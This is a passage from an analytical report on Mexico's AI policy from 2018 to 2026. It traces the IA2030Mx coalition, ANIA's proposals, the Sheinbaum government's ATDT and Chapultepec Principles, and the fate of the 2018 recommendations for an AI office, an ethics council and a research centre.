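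The two ranks are not comparable. Oxford Insights published its first index in December 2017 and no edition in 2018, so 22nd place almost certainly comes from the 2017 edition, which ranked only the 35 countries then in the OECD. The 68th place matches the 2023 edition, which covered 193 countries. Mexico was in the lower half of a list of mostly rich countries and later in the top 36% of a list of nearly every country, so much of the apparent fall comes from the longer list.

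Oxford Insights also changed what it measured. The 2023 edition combined 39 indicators on government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, far more than the first edition used. The 2019 edition is a better starting point because it was the first to cover almost all countries, though the company revised its method again in 2020. Mexico ranked in the low thirties in 2019 and later lost ground, but by fewer places than is usually reported.

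Even this smaller decline is weak evidence of harm. Having a national AI strategy raises a country's score on the index, so Mexico lost points for the lapse itself, whether or not it affected the use of AI in public services. Mexico could also have fallen in the ranking because other countries improved, since many governments published strategies between 2019 and 2023. Oxford Insights has an interest here too. It co-wrote the 2018 report and sells advice to governments, which are more likely to want that advice if they care about their rank. This is a reason to read the index with care, but it doesn't suggest that anyone adjusted Mexico's score.

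IPADE's *Mexico ranks 45th globally in AI readiness* presents a study by the business school IPADE, the consultancy Accenture and Empresas Globales that gives Mexico a better position, 45th in the world. The change from 68th to 45th is a recovery only if both ranks come from the same index. The study still attributes Mexico's position to gaps in infrastructure, research, the business ecosystem and regulation.

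## The IA2030Mx coalition and what became of the proposals

### Founding and growth

The IA2030Mx coalition kept the 2018 proposals in circulation after the federal government stopped working on them. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the outgoing government launched the coalition in 2018 with organisations from industry, civil society and academia, and that the idea came from that year's report. The OECD's database entry on the coalition's later work, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, describes a "citizen coalition" founded by nine institutions from all sectors and does not mention the government's part.

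Zapata and Gomez-Mont count ten original institutions. The tenth may be the federal government, but neither source lists the founders, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont name only C Minds. The government was involved, since CEDN referred people to the coalition's website. It also had good reason to want a partner outside government, because a coalition could continue after the president left office.

By 2020 more than 110 institutions were taking part in the coalition. Flores's *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* lists universities, companies, start-ups, public agencies and media among the members. The coalition wanted to widen the debate on AI, turn it into action and apply the OECD's AI principles to Mexican conditions. The membership figure shows broad interest, but not how many members did any of the work.

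### The consultation and the working groups

The coalition took over the job of consulting the country, which the government had promised to do in its March strategy. A national survey on AI came first. At the end of 2019 the coalition began to draft recommendations for a national strategy through six working groups:

- AI ethics
- governance, government and public services
- research and development
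- skills, capacities and education
- data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity
- Mexicans abroad

The participants call these recommendations "bottom-up", but they do not say how many people were consulted, what they were asked or how they were recruited. The OECD entry mentions only consultations with experts and stakeholders. Without those details, nobody can judge whether the results represent Mexican opinion or, like the interviews for the 2018 report, mainly the views of people who already worked with AI.

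C Minds, which had co-written the 2018 report and co-founded the coalition, was now in charge of drafting the next set of proposals. It chaired the groups, though the participants' wording does not make clear whether it led each one or the process as a whole. Its role is the best evidence that the coalition's work grew out of the report. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "bottom-up", because the members did not start from scratch.

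### The 2020 Agenda

The coalition published the *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial* in September 2020. Its six themes match the six working groups, though the IFT advisory council counts five themes because it combines ethics with governance. According to the OECD entry, the coalition intended the Agenda as an action plan for government, universities, civil society and industry. The coalition meant it to make companies more competitive while reducing inequality and limiting the social and environmental risks of AI.

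The 2020 Agenda kept most of the structure of the 2018 report, including separate themes for public services, research and skills. The coalition added cybersecurity to data infrastructure and replaced "ethics and regulation" with ethics alone, though it may not have dropped regulation, which could fit under several of the other themes. The only wholly new theme was Mexicans abroad. The IFT council gives the theme's title as bringing them closer, which suggests that the coalition hoped to draw on emigrants' skills and contacts.

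The coalition also changed the time frame, from the 2018 report's short, medium and long term to a target of 2030, when the second presidential term after Peña Nieto's ends. It is harder to tell which proposals came from the report and which from the Agenda, because the table by García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez merges the two. In the table, the national AI centre has branches in the states, but DataGovHub's summary of the 2018 report mentions none, so the coalition probably added them. The branches would have made the proposal more useful to states far from Mexico City, but also more expensive.

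### Whether the government adopted it

The OECD's database classes the Agenda as a national AI strategy with the status "active", and lists IA2030Mx and the "Secretary of Economy" as the responsible organisations. The entry is poor evidence that the Mexican government adopted the document, because it combines a government announcement, a coalition's proposals and a later alliance under one title. Its objectives are the five actions of the government's March 2018 strategy, in almost the same words, and it gives 2018 as the starting year. It lists ANIA, an alliance formed in 2023, as the main body carrying out the Agenda.

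Other catalogues have added to the confusion. The OECD's own posting of the text, *Mexico, Mexican National AI Agenda (2018-2030)* (2022), moves the start back to 2018 in its title and carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' alone. The Australian National University's library correctly classes the text as a civil society document, but lists it as the OECD's *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial* (2018), which gives the wrong author and year. An OECD reference list correctly gives the author as the IA2030Mx coalition and the year as 2020.

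The government probably never adopted the Agenda. López Obrador's administration issued its own National Digital Strategy a year after the Agenda appeared and built it around other priorities. Mexico scored 2.78 points for vision and institutions in the Latin American AI index (ILIA) in 2023 and zero in 2024, which would make little sense if a national strategy had been in force. The reference to the Ministry of Economy may mean that its officials took part in the coalition or supported the submission to the OECD, neither of which would commit the government to the proposals.

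### What the coalition could do without public authority

The OECD entry lists the Agenda's budget as €120,000 a year, about an eighth of what CEDN, itself a small office, spent in 2017. The money could pay for a few staff, meetings and publications, but not for a research centre or a programme of doctoral fellowships.

Even on such a budget, a coalition can bring together people who would not otherwise meet and give legislators a draft that several sectors already support. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report that IA2030Mx members were taking part in legislative initiatives by 2020. A coalition can also preserve knowledge across an election, which the federal government had failed to do.

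The IA2030Mx coalition could not make a ministry open its data or give citizens a right to challenge an automated decision. Its members could change their own organisations' practices, but for everything else they had to persuade officials.

Flores is more positive and credits the initiative with advancing research, attracting international partners and providing scholarships and training. But the account gives no figures or named programmes, and does not separate what the coalition achieved from what its member universities would have done anyway. Flores also describes infrastructure and lasting funding as unsolved problems and the government's austerity policy as an obstacle.

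The board was supposed to monitor the Agenda through a progress report. According to the OECD entry, an evaluation took place, but its results are not public. There is little sign that IA2030Mx was still active as a coalition in 2026, and by then ANIA had taken over its most visible role.

### ANIA and the proposals of 2024

Alejandra Lagunes, who had worked on Peña Nieto's digital agenda as the first head of CEDN, led the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA). She had become a Green Party senator by the time the alliance launched in the Senate on 20 April 2023. Six weeks later she introduced a motion asking CEDN and an interministerial commission on information technology to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and, if necessary, update it.

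In the motion *Proposición con punto de acuerdo*, Lagunes Soto Ruíz (2023) recounts the 2018 report and the government's strategy and concludes that Mexico's early start had not led to a policy across government. The motion also helps explain how a strategy announced in March could rest on a report published in June. Lagunes writes that the consultants' report was presented on 21 March 2018 and that the strategy was meant to advance its short-term recommendations. The consultants had probably presented their findings in March and released the full text later. Lagunes did not head CEDN at that point, and some other dates in the motion are wrong, but this one fits the order of events well.

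Such a motion is only a request, so CEDN did not have to act on it. But it is evidence of a link between ANIA and the 2018 work, because it shows that ANIA's leader knew that work and wanted the government to resume it.

In May 2024, shortly before the presidential election, ANIA published a proposed national AI agenda for 2024-2030. According to the OECD database page *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, ANIA coordinated the work in collaboration with UNESCO, with contributions from experts in government, business, universities and civil society. The timing was better than in 2018 because ANIA addressed its proposal to the next government before it took office, early enough for the new president to include it in the next National Development Plan.

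Robles Belmont and Sued (2026), two researchers at UNAM, call the proposal "pre-normative" in *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México*, meaning that it recommends laws and policies but has no legal force. ANIA wanted the government to include AI in the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy, teach it at every level of education and retrain workers. It also proposed more research spending, centres of excellence in AI, open-source software and controlled test environments for innovation in cybersecurity.

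Robles Belmont and Sued criticise the limited role that ANIA's proposal gives the state. They compare it with two OECD papers in which the role of governments includes investing in large-scale computing and restricting dangerous uses of AI. ANIA expected private investors to provide much of the infrastructure and relied more on raising awareness than on regulation. The researchers conclude that ANIA treats AI as a technology for Mexico to adopt rather than one to develop, and that this would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for local scientific capacity to grow.

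That criticism is fair on computing power, because a centre of excellence without access to large computers could do little to train its own advanced models. It is less convincing as a full account of ANIA's aims, because the proposal also called for more research and greater technological sovereignty. A simpler weakness is that ANIA recommended mapping the Mexican AI sector when the 2018 report and the March strategy had both already called for something similar. Six years later, the country apparently still lacked a map that policymakers could use.

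In 2024, the British Embassy, which had sponsored the 2018 report, sponsored a study that again proposed a national strategy and a public body for AI. According to the OECD database page *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, ANIA worked with the embassy on an analysis to promote technical exchange and "update the AI landscape in Mexico". This analysis was probably the 2024 study or the work that led to it.

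UNESCO assessed Mexico's readiness for AI in the same year. Its report, published by ONU México, the United Nations office in Mexico, includes recommendations for a national strategy and for the ethical development of AI. UNESCO has used the same method in many countries, so its recommendations need not have come from the 2018 report, even where they are similar.

### The Sheinbaum government

Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024 and created the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones (ATDT). Congress wrote the agency into the law on the federal administration, which it never did for CEDN. ATDT's main task is to put government procedures online, and it is also supposed to bring the government's technical staff together and make the government less dependent on outside suppliers. It is more a successor to CEDN than a version of the Office for AI that the consultants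 proposed.

In June 2025 ATDT and the federal science ministry, Secihti, held a meeting on AI and supercomputing. The programme, Secihti's *Foro Interinstitucional de Inteligencia Artificial y Supercómputo* (2025), describes the meeting as a way to speed up the use of both technologies in Mexico. In slides on Secihti's website, experts at the forum recommend that Mexico establish a national AI strategy with a long-term vision, balanced regulation and the involvement of universities, industry, government and civil society. A national strategy had also been the central recommendation of the consultants' report seven years earlier.

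The two bodies issued the Chapultepec Principles in January 2026. According to slides on AI in Mexico from gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026), the principles are that AI systems should operate transparently, under human supervision and with someone responsible for them, and that developers should be able to explain automated decisions and should prevent bias and discrimination. In Secihti's *Principios Chapultepec* (2026), the ministry warns that AI can deepen inequality and harm fundamental rights if people develop or use it without clear ethical criteria.

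These ideas are close to those in the federal guide of November 2018, which also covered transparency and bias. The resemblance alone does not prove that the guide influenced them, because the OECD, UNESCO and many governments had adopted similar principles in the meantime. Like the guide, the Chapultepec Principles are not binding. However, ministries have time to build them into contracts and procedures, because the government issued them with more than four years of its term left, whereas the 2018 guide came out only a month before Peña Nieto's term ended.

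A federal plan followed in September 2026. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that it combines ethical regulation, training and sovereignty over infrastructure. Salazar's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026) reports that it takes up the Chapultepec Principles and emphasises the potential of Coatlicue, a planned national supercomputer. This emphasis is a clear change from the ANIA proposal, in which Robles Belmont and Sued found little public investment in computing.

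In October a columnist wrote that Mexico was publishing its "first" national AI strategy, almost certainly the same plan. Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) criticizes the plan in its headline for coming late and promising more than it schedules. The column also notes that Mexico ranked eighth of 18 countries in the 2025 Latin American index, with 47.03 points against a regional average of 42.63. Calling the plan the first overlooks the five actions of March 2018, though it is defensible if a strategy must be a full policy document.

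Before the 2026 plan, Buenrostro Mercado, a researcher at the public technology centre Infotec, wrote that Mexico had no national instrument to coordinate its work on AI. The plan provides one. It comes from the federal government, so it meets the first condition for a national strategy as defined here. Whether it meets the others depends on its deadlines, its funding and the duties it gives to particular bodies. The complaint about scheduling suggests that deadlines are a weak point.

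### Three recommendations from 2018 to 2026

The most concrete proposals in the 2018 report included the Office for AI, the ethics council and the national research centre. Each would have been a new institution, so readers can check whether anything like it exists.

| Proposed in 2018 | Later versions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | AI agency, in a 2023 bill and the embassy's 2024 study | No separate office known; ATDT has an AI team |
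| AI ethics council | Ethics theme in the 2020 Agenda; Chapultepec Principles from Secihti and ATDT | Principles exist; no council known |
| National AI research centre | Centre with state branches, probably from IA2030Mx; ANIA's centres of excellence; Sheinbaum's national laboratory | Laboratory presented as a project in 2025; no confirmed opening |

The proposal for a public AI body has the longest documentary record. In October 2023, the gazette of the Chamber of Deputies published a bill to create a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. According to Flores, the agency would have written and carried out a national strategy and overseen the responsible use of AI. It would have had its own assets, federal budget funding and a 14-member board chaired by the president. These powers would have addressed CEDN's main weaknesses.

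The bill did not create the agency. Flores describes it as already founded in the opening summary, but explains in the main text that the proposal still had to pass through Congress. The British Embassy would have had little reason to propose an agency in 2024 if one had already existed. The embassy's proposal has a documented link to the 2018 report through its sponsor, while the bill may only reflect the same need.

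The consultants wanted an office that would help departments use AI. The nearest thing in operation is the AI Factory, a team at ATDT that does part of that job. Aguilar Alcántara (2026), in *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones*, reports that its 20 specialists build models for public enquiries, risk management and automating procedures. But building software for the government is different from coordinating a national strategy, and 20 people could not do both for the whole federal administration.

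The proposal for an ethics council has produced less. The coalition made ethics a separate theme, and the government has now issued principles, so the guidance that the council was supposed to write exists in some form. But Mexico still lacks a permanent body to interpret the guidance, examine difficult cases and award the quality marks that the consultants proposed. Lagunes's 2023 motion mentions a National Committee on Ethics and Emerging Technologies, supposedly created by the Ley de Fomento a la Confianza Ciudadana, a law mainly about reducing inspections for compliant businesses. The same passage dates the data protection law to 2020, while its own footnote gives 2010, so it is not reliable evidence that the committee exists.

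Several institutions have names similar to that of the research centre proposed in 2018, but none is known to have come from that proposal. Flores writes that Mexico founded a National Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence in 1990 and later renamed it the National Laboratory of Advanced Informatics. Lagunes's motion lists another national AI laboratory, opened in 2021, but the footnote refers to a Microsoft laboratory at UNAM. Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university, has its own AI centre.

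In April 2025, Sheinbaum presented another project, a national AI laboratory. Martinez (2025), in *Sheinbaum presenta proyecto del laboratorio nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, says it is meant to bring specialists together to develop scientific strategies of national importance. That is close to what the consultants wanted from a research centre, but the government could easily have taken the idea from other countries. If the laboratory opens and gets time on Coatlicue, Mexican researchers will have both the shared institution proposed in 2018 and the computing power that ANIA's proposal left largely to private investors.
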